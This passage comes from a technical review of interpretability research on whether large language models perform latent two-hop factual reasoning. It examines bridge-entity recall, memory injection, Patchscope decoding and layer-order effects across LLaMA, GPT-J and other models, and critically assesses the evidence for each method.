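If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find his mother, recalling him more strongly should make it treat the two-hop prompt more like "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues measure the similarity of the two outputs with a consistency score:

CnstScore = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ p(t) log q(t)

Here p2 and p1 are the next-token probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and the sum runs over all tokens t. The score rises towards zero as both prompts give high probability to the same tokens. Accuracy would miss some cases of two-hop reasoning, because a model that has wrongly learned that Stevie Wonder's mother was called Mary could carry out both hops and still answer "Mary".

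The test moves the hidden state in the direction that increases the entity recall score fastest:

h(α) = h + α ∇EntRec(h)

The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the derivative of the consistency score at α = 0 shows whether a tiny change towards "Stevie" makes the two outputs more similar. A positive derivative counts as a success.

For another invented example, suppose only two answers are possible. The one-hop prompt gives "Lula" a probability of 0.6 and "Mary" 0.4, while the two-hop prompt gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The consistency score is then −0.95. If a push towards "Stevie" changes the two-hop probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the score rises to −0.83. Only the direction of this change matters, not its size.

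The success rate peaked at 0.64 in the 7B model, 0.65 in 13B and 0.61 in 70B. A randomly initialized network stayed at 0.5, so training produced the effect, but it is modest and doesn't grow with model size. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why the compositionality gap had not narrowed in larger models, which got better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

Two outputs can become more similar without the model recalling a fact. The one-hop prompt contains the name "Stevie Wonder", and a push towards that name might make the outputs more alike for superficial reasons. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the log probability of the correct answer instead of the consistency score, using the 17,231 prompts for which all three models could recall the second fact. The peaks were slightly lower, at 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59, but still above chance, so the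 push tends to make the correct answer more likely.

A further comparison is harder to interpret. It used 9,734 prompts for which all three models completed the one-hop prompt correctly and 9,734 for which none did, with the same mix of composition types. The three models' peak rates were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.62 in the first set and 0.65, 0.65 and 0.61 in the second. The rates could be similar because models apply false beliefs in the same way as true ones, or because the push only moved the output towards names that are plausible for someone's mother, without retrieving anything about Stevie Wonder in particular.

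The depth of the effect also varies between models. In the 7B model it peaks at layer 30, which leaves only one layer in which attention can carry the change to the end of the prompt, too few for a lookup that takes several layers. In the 13B model it peaks at layer 14 of 40, which leaves plenty of layers for such a lookup.

### Do the two hops go together?

Yang and colleagues count a prompt as latent two-hop reasoning if it passes both tests at the same layer. In the 7B model, this happened in up to 46% of cases with entity substitution, compared with a baseline of 25%. That baseline assumes two coin flips. Each test alone succeeds more than half the time, however, so the joint rate would exceed 25% even if passing one test had nothing to do with passing the other. Multiplying the separate rates gives a fairer comparison:

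| Model | Substitution | First hop | Second hop | Product | Both hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | entity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 13B | entity | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 70B | entity | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 7B | relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 13B | relation | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 70B | relation | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The joint rates are close to what two unrelated hops would produce. This comparison is approximate because the two rates peak at different layers, so the product of the peaks is the most that unrelated hops could reach at any one layer. Still, the 7B joint rate could have been as high as 0.64 if every prompt that passed the second test had also passed the first. The joint count adds almost nothing to the two separate results, since it shows no sign that a model uses the singer on the same prompts where it identifies him.

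This does not refute the compositional route. The second test pushes the hidden state towards Stevie Wonder whether or not the model had identified him, so it can succeed on prompts where the first hop normally fails. The two tests measure whether each part can work, and a model might have both parts but not often use them together.

Yang and colleagues argue that their rates may be a lower bound, because they follow one layer and one token position at a time. This method probably misses cases in which a model identifies Stevie Wonder at one layer and uses him at another, or moves the information to a different token first. But some prompts also pass by chance or by association, which raises the rates, so the true frequency could be higher or lower. The dataset also did not exclude questions whose head and answer entities may have appeared together in training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues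 later excluded such questions in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

### Adding and erasing the bridge entity

Two other groups made larger changes to the hidden states in the same period. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, suspected that GPT-2 failed on two-hop prompts because it did not recall the bridge entity, so they supplied it. For "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", the missing entity is the Great Barrier Reef. They turned the tokens of its name into a vector with the unembedding matrix and added this vector to the output of one attention layer:

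a(ℓ) ← a(ℓ) + τ W_Uᵀ B

Here B has a one for each token of the name and zeros elsewhere, and τ sets the strength. The experiments covered every layer of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, with values of τ from 1 to 15.

At the best setting, the injection raised the probability of the correct answer on 106 hand-written prompts by an average of 45% in the small model and 68% in the large one. On 1,000 prompts generated from a database, the gains were 424% and 204%. Injecting common words at the same settings changed the probability by between −17% and +18% on average, so the choice of words mattered.

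The 424% gain is the least informative of these numbers. Before the injection, GPT-2 Small gave the correct answer an average probability of only 0.00086 on the generated prompts, and 0.0007 when the prompt named the bridge entity. It evidently hadn't learned most of the second facts, so injecting the bridge entity could do little to help. The hand-written prompts provide better evidence. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.157 on the two-hop versions and 0.28 when the prompt named the bridge entity. A 68% rise from 0.157 would give about 0.26 and close most of the difference.

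Even there, the words "Great Barrier Reef" may favour "Australia" whatever the question is. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this with LLaMA-2 7B in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. Memory injection raised the probability of the correct answer by 221% on the intended question, but raised the same answer's probability by 2,672% on unrelated questions. The second increase is so large partly because the starting probability was only 0.3%. Still, an injection that promotes the same answer to an unrelated question is not working through the second relation.

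Li and colleagues also looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the prompt. They averaged logit lens results over questions from the MQuAKE dataset and found that the bridge entity peaked at an earlier layer than the answer. They rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show the order of the two peaks but not their strength.

They then erased the bridge entity by changing the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, so that the lens would give the bridge entity's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary and leave the other scores alone. In both LLaMA-2 7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, erasing it at layers 15 to 20 made the correct answer less likely, while erasing random tokens had almost no effect. Of the experiments from this period, this one comes closest to showing that the model relies on the bridge entity, because it removes something the model computed by itself.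 But the erasure can't be as selective as intended, because the hidden state of LLaMA-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, too few to control the scores of 32,000 tokens independently. Erasing "France" may therefore also lower the score of "Paris". Erasing random tokens doesn't control for this, so a better comparison would be to erase a related word that is not the bridge entity.

To find where the model goes wrong, Li and colleagues took two-hop questions it had answered incorrectly and replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from the matching one-hop prompt. Replacing the attention output at the last token in layers 18 and 19 helped most. The one-hop run may already have extracted the answer by those layers, so the copied output may have supplied the answer directly.

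Their next step, a method called CREME, gives some evidence that the output copied from the one-hop prompt carried more than the answer. They edited the attention weights so that the two-hop prompt would produce this output, and then asked different questions about the same bridge entity. One edit used a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective. The model had answered "France", though the creator was the American Edgar Allan Poe. After the edit, it also changed its answer to where the creator died, from Paris to Baltimore. "American" alone would not single out Baltimore, so the edit seems to have made information about Poe available. On average, however, CREME raised the probability of the correct answer about 18-fold on the question used for the edit but little more than doubled it on other questions with the same first hop.

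The errors also suggest a problem with the second hop. The most common error type in 200 examples from MQuAKE, at 36%, was outputting the bridge entity. For example, when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN holds citizenship, LLaMA-2 answered "France". In another 12%, the model seemed to follow a direct association. For example, it gave Italy as the home country of the sport associated with the Italian footballer Giorgio Chinaglia, when the expected answer was England.

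### What has changed in newer models

Results from later models suggest that Yang and colleagues were too pessimistic when they wrote that the flat second-hop rate might indicate a fundamental limitation of the architecture or training of the time. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time.

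The two later models scored this high only when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without them, Opus 4 reached 17% and Gemini 46%. The numbers contain nothing about the answer, but they give the model more token positions to compute at. Gemini's result is somewhat uncertain because users cannot turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt rejected any response that came with reasoning, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. These results measure accuracy rather than the effect of changing the hidden state, so they don't overturn the LLaMA-2 measurements, but they show that better models can answer many more two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step.

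*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) also provides clearer evidence that models can combine facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o were trained on invented facts, so they could not have memorized the composed answers. They failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The early measurements could not directly test the bridge entity's influence on the answer, but more recent experiments do so by swapping it for another.

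Many models still often fail to combine two facts they know. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning turned off, using only questions whose single facts the model knew. The models answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in, they answered every question correctly. They can evidently follow two links without writing out the steps, so the difficulty lies in retrieving the facts from their weights while doing so.

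Work on small models suggests that this difficulty can be overcome. Zhang and colleagues had an 8-layer transformer that could not use a second fact it had seen only in isolation. They trained its upper layers further on single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words, and it became much better at the two-hop questions it had failed. They also tested a network whose top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, and which passes its hidden states through the network a second time. The second pass can use the same facts as the first, and this model learned to answer all the kinds of two-hop question they tested.

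## How a description is turned into a representation of an entity

If a model has resolved "the singer of 'Superstition'", its hidden state at the end of the phrase should be able to replace the state at the end of "Stevie Wonder", so that later layers can recall facts about him. Two other processes can make his name decodable without meeting this standard:

- Name assembly combines the tokens "Stevie" and "Wonder" into a representation of one person. The text itself contains everything needed to pick him out.
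- Enrichment, the first step of ordinary fact recall, adds attributes to an entity that the text has named. The hidden state at the song title may therefore contain "Stevie Wonder" while still representing the song.

When a question describes a singer only by his song, the description contains no part of his name, so the model has to retrieve the singer from its weights. The resulting representation must be of the singer rather than the song.

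### Assembling a name

Researchers understand name assembly best for single words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) made Llama 2 7B read common words in two pieces and compared the hidden state at the second piece with the state for the intact word. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but failed to reconstruct "error" from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of individual components from the successful run into the failed one. Counting layers from 0, the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap to a full representation of "poor". When the two words shared their first piece instead of their last, as "folder" and "food" do, copying this attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. The same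 two steps appeared in twelve models. Together they took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, the usual choice today, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors.

The hidden state at the last token of a name changes in a similar way. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found that in early layers, the hidden state at the end of a name like "Neil Young" quickly loses information about the individual tokens. The whole name can still be recovered, though. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, regenerated multi-token names from hidden states even for entities absent from the model's training data, so a model can combine a name's tokens without any stored facts about the entity.

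Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscope to follow this process in Vicuna 13B. They took the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a short description of an entity:

| Layer | What the model described | Apparent interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
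| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort | the title |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife | the title |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | the person |

The representation takes in the tokens of the name gradually, from last to first. Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in a question dataset. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers and then slowly less similar, perhaps because the placeholder in the second prompt interfered. Descriptions of the least popular entities were much less similar to Wikipedia's. The detail about Prince Charles may have come from the second run, so the experiment is better evidence of when the model assembles the name than of when it adds facts about the entity. The model also didn't resolve a description in this example. At layer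 5, the state represented a title that several women have held, but the text included the token "Diana", which could identify the woman meant.

Once the model has assembled a name, a single neuron can sometimes give access to the facts it has stored about the entity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for the MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to each of 200 well-known entities. The neuron was in layers 0 to 5 in 99% of cases. In 131 cases, reversing its activation impaired recall about that entity but not about others. They also took 109 questions the model could answer, replaced the name with "X", and gave "X" the average representation of an entity. The correct answer was then among the model's top five tokens in 1.8% of cases. Activating the entity's own neuron raised this to 63.3%, while activating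 another entity's neuron left it at 1.8%. They chose the strength of activation separately for each entity, which inflates the result. The effects were also weaker in other model families.

A description probably can't use this early access point in the same way, because the model must first recognise the song and then retrieve its singer. Hochman and colleagues found that a subject's hidden state was ready only around layer 8 in Qwen3 8B. The layers that contain these neurons have already run by then. A representation of Stevie Wonder built from a description would therefore have to form in another way, and it is unclear whether the second hop could use it.

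### Comparing descriptions with names

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, compared the two kinds of hidden state directly, using 200 everyday objects and three small models. Each prompt described an object without naming it and ended with "This object is called". The study compared the hidden state at "called" with the states after the object's name and after ten other names of similar familiarity and length. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct name, so a perfect score is 1 and chance is about 0.27. The logit lens provides a comparison:

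| Model | Similarity, half depth | Similarity, three-quarters depth | Logit lens, half depth | Logit lens, three-quarters depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The state after a description already resembles the state after the entity's name before the logit lens can reliably find that name. Removing the directions most closely tied to the name's tokens hardly changed the similarity, so the similarity reflects more than a prediction of the next word. However, a Patchscope performed near chance in two of the models and only slightly above chance in SmolLM2.

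Copying the state at "called" into a prompt without a useful description gave less favourable results. At half depth, the copied state raised the probability of the correct name hardly more than a state from an unrelated description did, but at three-quarters depth the gain was large. In a stricter comparison, the correct description made the name about twice as likely as a description of a closely related object did in the two smaller models, and about 70 times as likely in Phi-3-mini. The models may represent the kind of object first and the particular object later.

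These prompts required the model to give the name, so by three-quarters depth the state at "called" may only reflect preparation to write it. A two-hop question doesn't require the model to write the singer's name, so it matters whether a model also represents objects it fails to name. For some of these objects, the model could still choose the right description from four options. In matched pairs, their states were also not significantly less similar to the name's state than the states of objects it did name. A model may therefore represent an object it can't name, although with only 15 to 34 pairs per model, the study could easily have missed a difference.

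Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, examined the hidden state at the end of the description in models that generate both text and images. They took the hidden state at "animal" in "On which continent does the biggest land animal live?", rescaled it, and put it in place of "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The models drew an elephant. They tested five models, each on up to 16 two-hop questions that it answered correctly. In every model, the pictures showed the unnamed object at least two thirds of the time. Text lenses placed the object's name among their top ten words for at most four questions per model.

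The image generator may have inferred some of the entities itself. It might draw an elephant from a hidden state that represented only "very large land animal", just as a Patchscope can perform the hop it is meant to detect. Braun and colleagues also ran a harder test with 30 pairs of descriptions that end in the same word, such as an animal with a long trunk and a plant with a thick trunk. Both pictures were right in only 2 to 8 pairs across four models. If the two descriptions in a pair succeed independently, between a quarter and a half of single descriptions succeeded. Both meanings of an ambiguous word like "seal" were drawn correctly far more often, for 12.5 to 15 of 20 words in the same models (the halves come from averaging two word orders). Selecting a word's meaning is evidently easier than inferring an object that the text does not name, or at least the result is easier to draw.

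### One entity or several candidates

Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, propose that a model activates several candidate bridge entities, rather than finding or missing a single one, and applies the second relation to all of them at once. Their example asks for the first letter of the name of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of Llama-2-13B, the logit lens shows raised scores for "yellow", "brown" and "green". Around layer 30 of 40, the colours fade and the letters "y", "b" and "g" replace them in the same order.

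To test this on a larger scale, they used 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. The questions fall into 14 types, and the models were Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each question, Shalev and colleagues recorded the logit lens scores of 117 candidate countries at every layer and tried to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers:

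a2 = Q a1

a1 is the list of 117 country scores at one layer, a2 is the list of final answer scores, and Q is a matrix fitted by linear regression. Each combination of question type and layer has its own Q, which is the same for every celebrity. Each Q was tested on questions left out of the fitting.

From about two thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variance in the final answer scores on average. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, the country scores at layer 25 explained 86% of the variance. Country scores from the middle layers also predicted the final answer scores better than the answers' own scores at those layers did, as one would expect if the model had computed the country but not yet the answer.

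If a model does carry several bridges forward, its answer may differ from the one its highest-weighted bridge would give. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model asked for the currency of an actor's birthplace gives the United Kingdom a weight of 0.4, France 0.3 and Spain 0.3. A model that uses only the highest-weighted country answers "pound". A model that applies the second relation to all three gives the euro a weight of 0.6 and answers "euro". Its answer can therefore be right when its leading candidate is wrong, and vice versa. Removing France would not necessarily change the answer, because Spain also supports it.

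The regression doesn't show that models work this way, because Shalev and colleagues did not intervene on the candidates. They acknowledge that their analysis does not establish causality. A lens may also raise the score of "brown" because its vector resembles that of "yellow", even if the model represents only yellow. For capitals, the same kind of similarity could carry over to the answers, since Madrid may resemble Paris much as Spain resembles France. This explanation works less well for first letters. The matching order of candidates and answers is also limited evidence, because Shalev and colleagues measured it on scores averaged over many prompts, and such averages cannot show that one prompt activates several bridges.

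Their tests with invented people leave the same doubt. A matrix fitted to real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variance on average for 100 fictitious names. Shalev and colleagues conclude that the model reasons the same way whether or not it knows the person. But a Spanish-sounding name could raise the scores of both "Spain" and "Madrid" without the model deriving one from the other.

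Some evidence also suggests that models do not easily process several candidates in parallel. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that pretrained models given weighted mixtures of token vectors as intermediate thoughts tend to commit to a single token. This result may not apply to two-hop questions, because their candidates arise in the network's middle layers, whereas the mixtures were supplied as input.

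### Ambiguous descriptions, several names and wrong entities

Stevie Wonder and the blues guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan both recorded "Superstition", so "the singer of 'Superstition'" can fit either man. A lens that shows "Stevie" cannot distinguish them, and showing whether a model represents one or both would take a separate probe for each. Models handle ambiguous names, a related problem, fairly well when the context makes the meaning clear. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, found that Llama-2 7B mixes up the country and the US state of Georgia at layer 0 but separates them clearly by layer 8. They let the model read each sentence twice and used the second mention of the name, so words after the name could help identify the entity. A two-hop prompt doesn't offer that advantage. When the context leaves both singers possible, Shalev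 and colleagues' proposal predicts that both stay active, in proportion to how strongly the model associates each with the song.

Entities with several names can show whether a representation depends on the entity or on the wording. The neurons that Yona and colleagues found mostly stayed the same for misspellings of Barack Obama, for the FBI and its full name, and for Paris in several languages. But Troy and Helen of Troy share a neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, so some of these neurons may respond to part of a name. Sakata and colleagues found that names of the same entity cluster less well when they have few letters in common. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, the clustering score in Llama-2 7B was 0.5 out of 1. If two names for one team can produce such different states, a description that shares no words with the name may well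 produce a different state too. A low similarity between the state after a description of Stevie Wonder and the state after his name would then not prove that the model had failed to identify him.

A model can also resolve a description to the wrong entity. If it takes the singer to be Vaughan and names Vaughan's mother, it has carried out both hops, and only the first fact is wrong. Reading the wrong entity from a hidden state is not enough to diagnose this error. Braun and colleagues gave four models texts such as "A candle and a sandwich were on the table. He ate it." and used an image generator to draw the hidden state at "it". Each text had a second version, which in this case replaced "ate" with "lit". For two of the models, the pictures were never right for both versions of a text, and for a third they were right for both in 4 of 20 pairs. Yet these three models often answered correctly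 when asked which object the pronoun meant. They may have worked out the object at a later token, or represented it at the pronoun in a form that the image generator could not draw.

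## At which tokens and layers each hop is resolved

If a model answers by the compositional route, the bridge entity should appear at an earlier layer than the answer, and information should move from the description to the last position of the prompt in the layers between them. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) tests for this sequence in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

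### The bridge first, the answer later

One of their questions is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The two positions that matter are the last token of the head entity, "Imagine", and the last token of the prompt, "is". Both relations come before the song title in this wording, so the model has read nearly the whole question by the time it reaches "Imagine".

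Biran and colleagues generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and tried to remove those a model could answer by a shortcut. They dropped a question if the model still gave the right answer without the head entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). The first check removes questions the model can answer by guessing a popular entity, and the second removes those it can answer from an association such as the one between the song and Yoko Ono. Roughly 70,000 to 74,000 questions per model remained. A model that has memorized the answer to the whole phrase would pass both checks, so the filter makes the direct route less likely but doesn't rule it out.

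They then drew two groups of questions for each model. In the correct group (172 to 656 questions), the model answered both the first hop and the full question correctly. In the incorrect group (202 to 595 questions), it answered each single-hop question correctly but failed on the full question. To decode entities, they used a Patchscope, inserting the hidden state from each layer into every layer of a second prompt and sampling three continuations each time. An entity counted as decodable if at least one continuation named it. The table shows how often the bridge was decodable at the head entity and the answer at the last token, with the average layer of the first success in brackets.

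| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct group | Bridge, incorrect group | Answer, correct group | Answer, incorrect group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (9.1) | 73% (16.2) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 49% (7.7) | 48% (7.4) | 71% (16.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 46% (8.9) | 46% (11.9) | 74% (13.5) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 63% (27.1) | 57% (29.2) | 86% (30.7) | 50% (35.9) |
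| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% (5.4) | 78% (4.9) | 80% (14.1) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% (5.0) | 61% (6.3) | 77% (13.5) | 52% (17.2) |

In the correct group, the bridge appears 4 to 9 layers before the answer in every model. Finding the bridge in early layers is new compared with the logit lens results of Yang and colleagues, whose entity recall score mostly peaked near the last layer. In the early layers where the Patchscope detects John Lennon, his name is not yet among the logit lens's top tokens.

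Biran and colleagues also suggest that models fail when they resolve the bridge entity too late. The table supports this for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, where the bridge entity appears three and two layers later in the incorrect group, but not for Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, where it appears slightly earlier. They tested the idea more directly with back-patching, which copies a late hidden state into an earlier layer.

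The right answer could be decoded for 33 to 65% of the questions the models got wrong. Either the answer was present at the last position but the models did not output it, or the Patchscope performed the second lookup itself.

### How information reaches the last position

Biran and colleagues used three tests to detect information moving from the head entity to the end of the prompt. First, they blocked attention from the last position to the head entity's last token, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the answer changed. Second, they checked whether the bridge was the top token in what each attention or MLP layer added at the last position. Third, they applied the Patchscope at that position. In the correct group, at least one test was positive for 78 to 97% of questions. The first positive result came on average between layers 10 and 16 in the smaller models and at layer 29 in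 Llama 3 70B.

Blocking attention is the only one of the three tests that intervenes on the model, and the pooled figure doesn't show how often it changed the answer. Blocking also removes everything the last position could get from the title's final token, including which song the question is about, so a model that had stored "Yoko Ono" directly under the song would fail too. The test can show that the last position depends on the head entity, but not that it depends on John Lennon.

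The bridge entity could be decoded at the last position for 34 to 75% of the correctly answered questions. If the bridge had to reach that position before the second lookup, it should appear there before the answer does. In Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, it appeared later on average. In Llama 3 70B, the average was layer 35.2 for the bridge and 30.7 for the answer. These averages cover different questions, because each includes only the cases where the Patchscope found the entity. Still, they are compatible with the hidden state at "Imagine" already containing facts about Lennon, including his wife's name, in which case attention may extract the answer without first copying Lennon's representation to the last position.

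The final output appears later still. In Llama 2 7B, the predicted token first became the top token of an attention or MLP update at around layer 25. In the correct group of all six models, MLP updates promoted this token more often than attention updates did. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but the models differ, so the comparison is uncertain.

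The 8-layer transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts provides better causal evidence for the sequence. Its prompts give the head entity, the first relation and the second relation, in that order. The logit lens shows the bridge clearly at the first relation by layer 5, and the answer rises at the second relation only above that layer. Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 with one for the same entity from a different single fact. They also replaced the second relation's hidden state with one from a question with a different answer, to make sure the right answer was not already there. Late in training, the model usually still answered correctly. Replacing the bridge's state with random noise lowered accuracy, so this model needs the bridge before it can complete the second hop.

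### Word order changes where the first hop happens

In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model can resolve the bridge entity at the head entity, "Imagine", because the first relation, "performer", has already appeared. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied the reverse order, as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". At "Mozart", neither relation has appeared. The model can identify the mother only at "mother" or later, and at "mother" the second relation, "spouse", has still not appeared.

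Logit flow is a method for tracing which neurons raise the score of a model's output. In Llama 2 7B, it showed that for single facts, layers 7 to 20 mostly added features of the named person, and layers 20 to 31 combined these features with the relation to produce the answer. A two-hop question that goes through Mozart's mother therefore needs the early layers to add her features, but the model identifies her only in the deeper layers.

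Across 568 tested chains in which all three entities were people, the model favoured the right answer (Leopold, in the Mozart question) 52.3% of the time, the bridge (Maria) 42.4%, and the answer to the second relation applied to the head entity (Mozart's wife, Constanze) 5.3%. When the model wrongly answered with the bridge, it drew more on information from the position of the first relation than when it was right. That information arrived at around layer 28, where it could still activate some of the knowledge needed for the second hop, but it raised the bridge's score even more.

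Yu and colleagues therefore agree only partly with the idea that the second hop comes too late. The late layers contain useful knowledge, but the bridge entity competes with the answer. Activation patching and tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar trend. The position of the first hop, and probably its depth, changes with the wording, so the layers that Biran and colleagues found are probably not fixed properties of a model.

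### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of Patchscope to longer chains. They kept only the two-, three- and four-hop MQuAKE questions for which the model correctly answered both the full question and each individual fact. This left 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3 8B. A three-hop question has two bridge entities and a four-hop question has three. The table shows the average layer at which entities first became decodable.

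| Model | Hops | First bridge, at head entity | Last bridge, at head entity | Answer, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

For two hops, both models keep the order that Biran and colleagues reported. For three hops, the answer appears before the last bridge, even though it should depend on that bridge. For four hops in Llama 3, the answer appears before even the first bridge. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion.

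Among the Llama 3 questions where both the first bridge entity and the answer could be decoded, the answer came before the bridge, reversing the expected order, in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The averages for two-hop questions do not show this inversion.

Liu and colleagues explain this with what they call probabilistic recall and extraction. In the shallow layers, MLPs recall many entities that fit the context, including answers to later hops. This happens at the head entity as successive layers add information, and also at later tokens, where the words read so far can bring up an answer without a fully resolved bridge. Attention in the deep layers then selects the answer from this material. They write the probability of the answer e_n to a prompt x as a sum over paths π:

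P(e_n | x) = Σ P(π | x) P(e_n | π, x)

One path recalls each bridge entity in turn, and another recalls the answer directly. Suppose, for illustration, that the first path has a weight of 0.7 and gives the right answer with probability 0.6, while the direct path has a weight of 0.3 and a probability of 0.9. The total probability of a right answer is 0.42 + 0.27 = 0.69, and the answer cannot be attributed to a single path. This sum only describes the process, since the experiments do not estimate the weights.

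### What early decodability can mean

The earliest layer at which a Patchscope produces the answer is a fragile measure because a single success determines it. In a 32-layer model, inserting one hidden state at every layer and sampling three continuations each time gives 96 chances for the answer to appear. If the answer appears by chance in one of every 430 continuations, the Patchscope will succeed for about one source layer in five, and the first success will come at around layer 4 on average, even if the hidden states contain nothing about the answer.

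Liu and colleagues recognized that continuations from shallow layers can contain common countries and cities at random, so they repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of continuations least similar to the question. The inversion for four-hop questions in Llama 3 remained but shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 when they filtered across the whole dataset and to 0.8 when they filtered each question separately.

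An answer can also be present at an early layer without resulting from a lookup. When a model recalls a single fact, the relation alone can raise the scores of many possible answers, and Agarwal found that information about the relation reaches the last position long before information about the entity. If Llama 3 8B behaves similarly on longer chains, an answer that appears at the last position at layer 4 may reflect the kind of answer requested more than the person or song in the question. Unlike Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also did not screen out questions that a model can answer without the head entity or the first relation.

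To test whether the early signal matters, researchers ran the model once normally and once with noise added to the head entity. They then copied hidden states from the noisy run into the normal one, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing hidden states from early layers had a larger effect at the last few tokens than at the head entity, especially for longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the head entity mattered much more.

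This result weakens the case that early answers drive the output in Llama 3, the model in which the inversion is clearest. The evidence from GPT-J is stronger, but it doesn't show what the shallow states contribute, because the replacement changes everything in a state that depends on the head entity. The important content could be the answer, a bridge entity or the head entity itself. Replacing the output of deep attention layers at the last token also lowered the probability, as expected if these layers select the answer.

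### Whether the two accounts conflict

These findings conflict only if the sequential account is meant to describe every question. A model that composes the two hops must retrieve the bridge entity before the second lookup, but an association can bring up the same answer earlier, at a different token. Biran and colleagues expect other routes to exist. Shalev and colleagues found the usual order in averages from four models, with bridge candidates fading as answers rose, but individual questions could still be exceptions.

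When the answer appears early, two interventions would show whether the output depends on the bridge or on that early answer. One is to replace only the bridge, one layer at a time, and check whether the output changes to match. The other is to remove the early answer from the last position and check whether the output stays the same. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports part of the first test. The paper is mainly about facts that models learn through further training, but it also examines how unmodified models read the bridge.

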